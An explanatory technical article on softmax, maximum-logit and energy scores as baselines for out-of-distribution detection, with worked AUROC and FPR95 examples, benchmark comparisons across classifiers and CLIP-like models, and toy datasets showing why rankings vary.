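# Softmax and logit scores as baselines for detecting out-of-distribution data, and why their results vary between benchmarks

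## The scores, the tasks and the way detectors are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution a machine-learning model was trained on. In most of this research the model is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, even if none fits. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will label a photograph of a house number as one of the ten, sometimes with a probability close to one. A detector therefore gives each input a score and accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) if the score is at or above a threshold. It flags the rest, so that a person or a cautious fallback rule can take over.

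The detectors that need the least computation use only numbers the classifier already computes. They are post-hoc, meaning an engineer can add them to a trained network without retraining it. Three are standard baselines: the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score. All three do well on some benchmarks and little better than chance on others. This variation comes partly from the scores and partly from the benchmarks, which differ in which inputs a detector should flag.

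### From image to score

A classifier processes an image in layers. The last layer but one produces a list of numbers called features, which summarise what the network has extracted from the picture. The final layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class and adds a constant, which yields one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With n classes and logits z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, the probability of class i is

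pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The three scores come from different points in this calculation:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ
- Maximum logit = the largest of z₁, …, zₙ
- Energy score = log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives a picture the logits 2, 6 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 403.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The MSP is 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976. The maximum logit is 6, and the energy score is the logarithm of 413.5, or 6.02. With n classes, the MSP always lies between 1/n and 1. The other two scores have no fixed range, so a value of 6 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores the same classifier gives familiar pictures. The MSP depends only on sharpness, which is how far the top logit stands above the rest, while the maximum logit and the energy score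 also depend on level, the absolute size of the logits.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds or thousands of classes, where a familiar picture can get a low MSP because several similar classes share the probability. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, which is based on free energy in physics. The paper defines energy as −T log Σ exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a temperature, and this value is lower for familiar data. Setting T to 1 and flipping the sign, as the paper does when comparing the score with a threshold, gives the formula above, so a higher value on any of the three scores means the input is more like the training data. *TriScore* (2026), a recent detector, uses this formula as a building block,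 after first subtracting each class's average logit on ID data.

According to *CORE* (2026), the simplest post-hoc detectors use only the classifier's output, in contrast to scores computed from the features. The usual feature-based comparison is the Mahalanobis distance from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). This method models the training features of each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own centre and a spread shared by all classes. A new input's score is the negative of its squared distance to the nearest centre, with each direction scaled by the shared spread in that direction.

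### Two measures, worked by hand

The most common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Suppose five ID images score 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five OOD images score 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The ID images at 10, 9 and 8 each score higher than all five OOD images, the one at 6 scores higher than four, and the one at 3 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 15 + 4 + 2 = 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means that OOD images tend to score higher than ID images.

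FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, meaning that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images. With only five ID images, it has to accept all of them, so the threshold drops to 3. Three of the five OOD images (scoring 7, 5 and 4) also reach that threshold, so FPR95 is 60%, where lower is better.

AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 5.5 instead of 3, the AUROC would rise from 84% to 92%, while FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%. This is because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over all of them. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can be used to compare a detector that outputs probabilities with one that outputs unbounded logits.

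Papers differ in whether they treat ID or OOD images as the positive class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of standardised benchmarks, treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. On the original ten scores it is 40%, because a threshold high enough to catch the OOD image at 7 also flags the ID images at 6 and 3. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

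### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested whether the score separates a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes, and whether it separates in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. *VOLTA* (2026) still describes MSP as the simplest and most widely used post-hoc baseline.

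The AUROC for detecting the classifiers' mistakes was 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). It fell as the task got harder, with the classifiers' error rates rising from 1.7% to 5% to 20.7%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested OOD detection on text and speech as well as images. They trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort newsgroup posts by subject, tag words in *Wall Street Journal* articles with their parts of speech, and recognise the sounds of English in recorded speech. They then tested each classifier on data from other sources.

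| Training data | OOD test data | AUROC | Mean MSP on the OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in various typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
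| Clean English speech | The same speech with background noise | 98–100% | 52–60% |
| Clean English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The results already vary widely. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weak weblog result to weblogs being closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are.

The speech result depended on the network. Noise more than doubled the number of edits needed to correct the output of the recogniser behind the 98–100% figures. A second, differently designed network was much more robust, misclassifying 29.7% of clean audio frames and 30.4% of distorted ones. On the same kinds of noise, the MSP's AUROC was lower for this network, at 68–94%. The paper's explanation is that the noise hardly affected the second network's classifications and so had little effect on its softmax probabilities. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in more than robustness, so the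 comparison is not controlled.

The last column of the table illustrates the paper's repeated warning that the MSP is misleading as a measure of confidence in any single prediction. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to the digit classifier, its top probability averaged 91%, although the images contained no digits and every prediction was therefore wrong. Even on misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the MSP averaged 80%. The paper attributes these inflated values to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The MSP is still useful for ranking inputs against one another. Real digits usually scored even higher than noise, so the AUROC for separating the two was 90%.

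### New classes and changed appearances

Test data can differ from training data through semantic shift or covariate shift, both of which *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines formally. Under semantic shift, the test and training classes do not overlap, so the classifier never learned the test classes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes, but the relation P(y|x) between an image and its label does not. For example, images of the same classes can look different when the lighting changes, a lens goes out of focus or a hospital buys a new scanner.

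*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changes of class and changes in appearance as independent kinds of shift, each of which someone might want to monitor. Real datasets usually mix them. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in content, but also in framing, colour and texture, and a detector may respond to any of these differences. Whether an image belongs to a new class also depends on what the classifier learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a network that separates dogs from vehicles. A cat is a new class if the categories are "dog" and "vehicle", but if the network has in effect learned "animal" and "vehicle", a cat is only an unusual animal.

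Researchers grade new-class data by difficulty. *COOkeD* (2025) uses a definition in which near-OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD data also look markedly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, since both show individual objects in a similar style. They count digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found the classes too varied to sort by content, so they grouped datasets by how well existing detectors did on them and labeled the harder ones near. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets partly because those sets were selected for being harder.

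Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to the word "near". In their example of a classifier that tells apes from bears, a meerkat is near-OOD and a house number is far-OOD. Standard OOD tests leave out images that are nearer than either, such as an ape of a species missing from the training data or a noisy photograph of a species the classifier was trained on.

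Corruption benchmarks supply altered images of known classes in bulk. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
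- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each kind comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. The damage can range from hard to notice at severity 1 to obliterating the object at severity 5. Four further kinds (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning, so that researchers don't have to tune methods on the test corruptions. CIFAR-10-C is the companion set made from CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these sets to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on damaged images, not to test detectors. Researchers who later use them to test detectors have to decide for themselves whether a detector should flag a damaged image.

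### Three tasks under one name

Whether a detector should flag an image can depend on the task. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs might correctly label a blurred photograph of a dog. In new-class detection, the detector should accept the image because dogs are a known class. In shift detection, which aims to flag anything from a changed distribution, the detector should flag it because the training photographs were sharp. In failure detection, which aims to flag the classifier's errors, the detector should accept it because the label is correct.

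| Input | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | Dog | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Sharp dog | Cat | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred dog | Dog | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred dog | Cat | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Sharp car | Dog | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The car should be flagged in all three tasks, but the correct decision for most of the dogs varies between tasks. That decision depends only on the data in the first two tasks, while in failure detection it also depends on the classifier. If a better network recognised the second blurred dog, for example, the correct decision for that image would change from "flag" to "accept".

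New-class detection suits a system that should collect examples of unfamiliar objects or hand them to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), treats this as the standard meaning of OOD detection and considers open-set recognition the same problem. It calls the detection of changed appearance "sensory anomaly detection" and lists industrial inspection and image forensics among its applications. A team that maintains a deployed classifier may also want to detect such changes, for instance to learn that a camera has changed before accuracy suffers. Failure detection suits settings such as medical diagnosis, where the danger is a wrong answer that nobody questions.

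Jaeger and colleagues argue that much of the literature mixes these purposes. Many papers state the aim of catching a classifier's failures but test only whether a score picks out new classes. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting a sharp image of a dog that the classifier has labeled a cat. Jaeger and colleagues recommend measuring failure detection with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over every possible threshold. Lower is better. AURC reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the score.

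The largest disagreement is over how to treat altered images of known classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that earlier work either left these images out of the test or counted them as OOD. They consider counting them as OOD a mistake, since a classifier ought to generalise to them. Their full-spectrum evaluation divides the data into ordinary ID, covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images. A good score should be high for both ID groups and low for both OOD groups. In their benchmark for CIFAR-10 classifiers, a detector must accept images from CIFAR-10-C. In their chest X-ray benchmark, it must accept scans from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to ImageNet. They count as ID the images in ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions), ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected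 test set) and a sample of ImageNet-C, partly because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurry dog unknown.

Whether shifted images of known classes count as ID or OOD changes the AUROC even when every score stays the same. If two blurred pictures of known classes, with scores of 4.5 and 3.5, are added to the ten images above, the AUROC falls from 84% to 74% when they count as ID, as in full-spectrum evaluation. It falls only to 83% when they count as OOD, as in shift detection. The two views conflict more clearly when a benchmark compares clean images directly with corrupted ones. An AUROC of 50% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10-C is a complete failure at shift detection, but it is the desired result under the full-spectrum view.

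## What each score keeps and discards

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged, so the MSP holds no information about the logits' overall level. If all the logits rise by 5, every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by exp(5), which cancels from the numerator and denominator. The maximum logit and the energy score, however, both rise by 5.

A single equation connects the three scores. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so

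energy score = maximum logit − log MSP

The logarithm of 1 is zero, and any MSP below 1 has a negative logarithm. If two images have the same maximum logit, the one with the lower MSP therefore has the higher energy score. The energy score goes up as the classifier becomes less decided, which is odd for a number that should be high for familiar images. Three sets of logits show the consequences:

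| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and clear | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Weak but clear | 4, −2, −3 | 0.997 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Strong but split | 8, 7.5, 1 | 0.622 | 8 | 8.47 |

The MSP gives the two clear images the same score and ranks the split one as least familiar. The maximum logit gives the two strong images the same score and ranks the weak one as least familiar. The energy score ranks the split image as most familiar. Which ranking is right depends on what the images show. The split logits could come from a familiar dog that looks like two of the breeds on the class list, or from an unknown animal that resembles two known ones. The MSP would be misleading for the dog because it ranks the image as least familiar, while the other two scores would rate the unknown animal as too familiar.

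The energy score and the maximum logit are usually close. They differ by −log MSP, which is near zero for most images when the classifier is confident about most of them. With n classes the MSP is at least 1/n, so the difference is at most log n, which is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats the energy score as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 48.23% for the maximum logit, 48.25% for the energy score and 37.17% for the MSP on one CIFAR-10 classifier.

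Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged, but rescaling the logits changes it. Halving 8, 2 and 1 gives 4, 1 and 0.5, which narrows the gaps and lowers the MSP from 0.997 to 0.926. If an unfamiliar image produces a weaker response, with every logit closer to zero, all three scores fall. The scores conflict when the overall level of the logits and the gaps between them change separately.

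### The effect of the number of classes

Suppose a classifier assigns an image's top class a logit of 7 and every other class a logit of 0. With n classes, the MSP is 1 / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−7)]. That is 0.99 for 10 classes but only 0.52 for 1,000, because the other 999 classes each receive a small share of the probability. The maximum logit stays at 7, while the energy score rises from 7.01 to 7.65. With 1,000 classes, the top logit would have to be 11.5 above the others to give an MSP of 0.99.

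This drop does not in itself make the MSP a worse detector, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, and a classifier uses the same number of classes for every image. If all the other logits are equal, a larger gap between the top logit and the rest gives a higher MSP, whether there are 10 classes or 1,000. The ranking gets worse when some in-distribution images have several logits close to the top one and others have none, as happens when the class list contains many similar breeds or species.

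*MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) measured the effect on trained networks. The paper trained classifiers on random selections of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested each one on plants, scenes and textures from outside ImageNet. The average FPR95 of the MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. More classes also make the classification task harder, so the softmax denominator may not be the main cause. With all 1,000 classes, the energy score had an FPR95 of 71.03%, so changing the score recovered only a small part of the loss.

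### The 2019 argument for the maximum logit

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit because a familiar image can have a lower MSP when other classes have logits close to the highest one. The maximum logit doesn't depend on those other logits, so the split image in the table above scores as high as the strong and clear one.

The test of this idea used two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet-1K and the other on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The table gives the AUROC for each OOD set as a percentage.

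| OOD images | ImageNet: MSP | ImageNet: maximum logit | Places365: MSP | Places365: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Two-valued noise | 89 | 98 | 89 | 93 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 80 | 79 | 72 | 98 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 65 | 79 |
| LSUN scenes | 75 | 77 | – | – |
| Places365 scenes | 79 | 83 | – | – |
| 69 unseen kinds of scene | – | – | 61 | 64 |
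| Reported mean | 85.2 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 85.8 |

The ImageNet results for the MSP average 83.8%, not the reported 85.2%, so the maximum logit gained about 3.5 points there. On Places365 it gained nearly 10 points, but about half of that comes from the blobs. It gained only 3 points on the 69 unseen kinds of scene, which are the closest to a realistic new class. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference (90.08% against 90.22%), as their argument predicts.

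The 2022 version of the paper added harder tests. For classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, which has thousands of classes, the OOD images were of species missing from the class list. With a convolutional network, the average AUROC was 54.6% for the MSP and 63.2% for the maximum logit. For mammals, it was 45.0% for the MSP and 50.0% for the maximum logit, the latter equal to random guessing.

Photographs with several labels support the argument most clearly. A picture of a person on a horse should produce two high logits, but the softmax splits the probability between the two classes. The AUROC was 74.2% for the MSP and 90.9% for the maximum logit on PASCAL VOC, and 70.7% and 90.3% on COCO. These networks learned to predict each label separately, so the MSP was a poor fit from the start.

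The maximum logit may not work equally well for every class list. A network trained on more classes learns different logits, and the largest of 1,000 logits tends to be higher than the largest of ten, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that the number of classes does not affect logits because nothing normalises them, but this is true only of the formula, which contains no sum over classes.

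### The 2020 argument for the energy score

Liu and colleagues started from the fact that the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both of these tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. By this equation, their maximum logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so the maximum logit would have separated this pair just as well. The MSP also ranked the two images correctly, and its small margin matters only if many other familiar images score below 0.99.

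They also gave a deeper reason for using the energy score, based on probability density, which is high for the kinds of image that are common in the training data. They treated exp(zᵢ) as proportional to the joint density of an image and class i. Summing over the classes gives the density of the image itself, which is then proportional to the exponential of the energy score. If the constant of proportionality is the same for every image, ranking images by energy score also ranks them by density.

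Ordinary training does not guarantee this, however. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class, and this loss depends only on the class probabilities. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) points out that adding any function of the image to all its logits leaves these probabilities unchanged but changes the energy score by the function's value. Two networks with identical probabilities and losses can therefore rank the same images by energy in opposite orders. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses the same shift in logits to show that a network can minimise an energy loss and the classification loss independently.

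Trained networks may still have informative logit levels, but the loss does not ensure this, so it has to be measured. *TriScore* points out that logits can also carry fixed offsets for particular classes. A high energy score may therefore partly reflect which class the network chose.

Liu and colleagues found that replacing the MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 80.41% to 73.60%. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC on the textures set fell from 88.50% to 85.22%. Most of the improvement was therefore at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

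### The same formulas on vision-language models

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between level and sharpness to explain why the best detector changes from dataset to dataset. It studies vision-language models, whose logits differ from those of an ordinary classifier. The best known is CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training brings the lists of matching pairs closer together.

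Such a model can classify images without further training. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the phrase that best matches the image. The logit for a class is the cosine of the angle between the lists for the image and the phrase, so it lies between −1 and 1.

CLIP normally multiplies the cosines by 100 before the softmax. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) proposed a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM), which by default skips this multiplication. MCM is therefore the MSP computed at a temperature 100 times higher. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

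This change of scale alters what the formulas measure. Suppose one image matches three classes with cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, while another matches all three at 0.25:

| Score | Cosines 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | Cosines 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, cosines times 100 | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| MCM, raw cosines | 0.350 | 0.333 |
| Energy score, cosines times 100 | 30.01 | 26.10 |
| Energy score, raw cosines | 1.3494 | 1.3486 |

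On raw cosines, the energy score barely notices that the first image has a favourite class. De la Jara and colleagues derive the reason. When the logits differ little compared with the temperature, n classes and a temperature of 1 give approximately

MCM ≈ 1/n + (maximum logit − mean logit) / n

energy score ≈ log n + mean logit + (variance of the logits) / 2

MCM thus ranks images by how far the maximum logit is above the mean, which De la Jara and colleagues call sharpness. In their main benchmarks, replacing MCM with this difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points. They define level as the maximum logit. Raw cosines have a tiny variance, so the energy score computed on them follows the mean logit rather than the maximum.

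Some of these results apply to every softmax classifier, and others only to logits like CLIP's:

| Result | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| A common shift of the logits leaves the MSP unchanged and moves the other two scores | Any softmax classifier, at any temperature |
| Energy score = maximum logit − log MSP | Any softmax classifier at temperature 1; at temperature T, the last term is multiplied by T |
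| The MSP ranks images by maximum minus mean logit | Only when the temperature is high compared with the spread of the logits |
| The energy score follows the mean logit | Only when the temperature is high compared with the spread of the logits |

An ordinary classifier's logits can differ by ten or more, so the approximations fail. With logits of 8, 7.5 and −20, the top logit is 9.5 above the mean, compared with 4.3 for the strong and clear image. But the MSP is only 0.62, because it depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits.

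The softmax may also affect the two kinds of model differently. Ming and colleagues argue that CLIP's cosines are so similar across classes that a softmax at a suitable temperature helps to bring out the differences. Their proof that the softmax reduces false acceptances for CLIP-like models requires a temperature above a certain minimum. Cross-entropy training, by contrast, already pushes the correct logit far above the rest, and a softmax can then make the network look overconfident.

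### An audit across seventeen datasets

De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on CLIP, using seventeen ID datasets. Besides the MSP, maximum logit, energy score and MCM, they included three detectors that use more information:

- GL-MCM adds a comparison between the class names and individual patches of the image.
- The Mahalanobis distance needs a sample of ID images, which the audit sorted into classes using CLIP's own predictions.
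- NegLabel also compares the image with words unrelated to the classes, taken from the lexical database WordNet.

Most of the ID datasets shared one pool of OOD images, but CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST had their own OOD sets. The table shows FPR95 in per cent for nine of the seventeen datasets. Random guessing would score 95.

| ID dataset | MSP | MCM | Maximum logit | Energy | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
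|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 61 | 75 | 97 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 23 | 2 | 21 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 34 | 8 | 0 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 98 | 61 | 22 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 97 | 40 | 16 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| Infograph (information graphics) | 90 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
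| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 70 | 18 | 17 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 83 | 65 | 78 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST | 35 | 32 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Worst result in the audit | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

MCM beats the maximum logit on ImageNet (61% against 75%, where lower is better) but loses on CUB-200 (23% against 2%). De la Jara and colleagues suggest that MCM does better on ImageNet because one of the 1,000 class names tends to match a familiar image much better than the rest, while no name stands out for an unfamiliar image. On CUB-200, the overall level of the logits separates the birds from the other images almost perfectly, but MCM discards that level.

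The MSP does much worse than MCM on CUB-200, at 77%, although the two differ only in temperature. This fits the 2019 argument about similar classes, since the softmax splits the probability among similar species at CLIP's usual temperature. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) had already found that the highest cosine similarity, without a softmax, works well after fine-tuning, especially on datasets of similar classes.

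Satellite images and line drawings are unlike the photographs that CLIP's class phrases describe, so even in-distribution ones don't clearly match any one class. In a second test with all the images, MCM had an AUROC of only 20.2% on EuroSAT, so OOD images usually scored higher than the satellite images. The energy score reached 95.9% on EuroSAT but only 41.2% on ImageNet. This failure is specific to raw cosines, where the energy score follows the average match, so it isn't evidence against using the score on an ordinary classifier.

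Every detector, including those with extra information, had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Whatever the ID data, about 90% of the extra words NegLabel used matched those chosen for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, these words lowered FPR95 by about 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by about 7 on CIFAR-100 and 38 on MNIST.

The choice of OOD images also affects these numbers. Ming and colleagues had reported an average FPR95 of 7.09% for MCM on CUB-200 using scenes, textures and plants, compared with 23% in the audit. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every image that might show an ID class from the shared pool, and they describe the tests that use this pool as stress tests rather than strict tests of new classes.

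A separate comparison tested five of the seven detectors on three vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. Its eighteen datasets were grouped into thirteen units, and in seven of these the best detector depended on the model. On CIFAR-10, for example, the maximum logit was best for CLIP and SigLIP2, and MCM for PE-Core. A ranking of detectors may therefore not carry over from one model to another, even on the same data.

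Whether the maximum logit suits long class lists may depend on the model. When De la Jara and colleagues gave CLIP increasingly large selections of ImageNet classes in their audit, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM. Adding a class name to CLIP leaves the existing cosines unchanged, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise, and an unfamiliar image has another chance to match a class well. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the maximum logit did better than the MSP on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The two results are compatible because MCM compares the top class with the average of all classes, while the MSP of an ordinary classifier depends mostly on the classes with logits close to the top one.

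### A guard that checks both level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues turned their explanation into a method, the Complementary Evidence Guard, which wraps around an existing detector. It requires a sample of ID images, 1,000 in the main tests, but no labels and no OOD images. For each new image, the guard works as follows:

1. It computes the original detector's score, a level score and a sharpness score. The level score combines the maximum logit with the average best match of ten image patches. The sharpness score combines the maximum minus the mean logit with a measure of how far the strongest region of the image stands out.
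2. It converts each score into a percentile among the ID sample.
3. It takes the lowest of the three percentiles as the final score.

An image at the 80th percentile for the original detector, the 60th for sharpness and the 3rd for level therefore scores 3%. Averaging the three percentiles would obscure the unusual value because the other two are ordinary.

The main test used ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, with equal weight for the ImageNet pair, the CIFAR pair and MNIST. The guard lowered the average FPR95 of every detector:

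| Detector on CLIP | FPR95 alone | FPR95 with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Energy score, raw cosines | 68.0% | 32.1% |
| MCM | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| GL-MCM | 38.1% | 28.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| NegLabel | 56.4% | 29.2% |

The choice of detector also mattered less. Among detectors that need neither WordNet nor a fit to ID features, the difference between the best and the worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3.

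Taking a minimum makes any detector more conservative, so De la Jara and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the gain. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's FPR95 from 42.6% to 54.1%, and replacing them with the entropy or the variance of the logits gave 47.2%. Adding only sharpness to MCM gave 37.5%, while adding only level gave 32.0%, close to the full guard's 30.5%. This is good evidence that the gain comes mostly from level, which MCM lacks.

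The gains are less dependable outside the original setting. De la Jara and colleagues developed the guard on smaller versions of the same five tasks, so the main test does not measure how well it works on new ones. Across thirteen groups of ID data on CLIP, the guard improved 61 of 65 combinations of detector and data. But with three detectors on nine versions of CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, it made FPR95 worse in 55 of 135 cases, by as much as 16 points. An uninformative level or sharpness score can make the guard reject familiar images that the original detector would have accepted.

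A milder version gives the original percentile two thirds of the weight and the minimum one third. It improved 110 of the 135 cases and never raised FPR95 by more than about one point, but its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full guard. De la Jara and colleagues chose these weights after seeing where the full guard failed, so the milder version still needs testing on new data. Neither version can detect an unfamiliar image that looks ordinary on all three scores.

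## Constructed cases and the argument that confidence answers a different question

A softmax probability only compares the classes on the list with one another. If a classifier knows cats and dogs, an MSP of 0.99 means that the image fits one of them much better than the other, which can be true of an aeroplane. Whether the image is unfamiliar is a separate question. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is OOD as

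π · p(x | OOD) / [(1 − π) · p(x | ID)]

where p(x | OOD) and p(x | ID) are the probability densities of x in the two distributions. The formula contains no class labels, so confidence in a label is useful for detection only if it tends to fall as these odds rise. It is easy to construct data where it does and data where it does not.

### Two toy datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built two datasets of points in a plane to explain why no detector was best on all 16 of their pairs of image datasets. They compared the MSP of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line, with a distance score, the negative of the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classified every ID test point correctly, but their AUROCs for detecting OOD points were very different:

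| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ID class 1 | Cluster around (−10, −10) | Ring around (−5, −5), plus outliers near (−0.8, −0.8) |
| ID class 2 | Cluster around (−2, −2) | Ring around (8, 8) |
| OOD points | Cluster around (6.5, 6.5) | Cluster around (0, 0) |
| AUROC of the MSP | 0% | 100% |
| AUROC of the distance score | 100% | 32.5% |

In the first dataset, a boundary halfway between the classes passes through (−6, −6). The ID points are about 5.7 units from this line and the OOD points about 17.7. The gap between a linear classifier's two logits grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If it grows by 1 per unit, the MSP is about 0.997 for a typical ID point and 0.99999998 for a typical OOD point, so the MSP ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The other logit scores can fail the same way. If the two logits are equal and opposite, the maximum logit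 is half the gap, and the energy score also rises with the gap.

In the second dataset, the OOD points lie between the classes and closer to the boundary than any ID point, so they get the lowest MSPs. The distance score fails because of the outliers, whose centre is only about 1.1 units from the centre of the OOD points. Neighbouring points are 1.7 units apart on one ring and 1.0 on the other, and Tajwar and colleagues held out half of the ID points for testing. As a result, many ID test points are farther from the nearest training point than the OOD points are.

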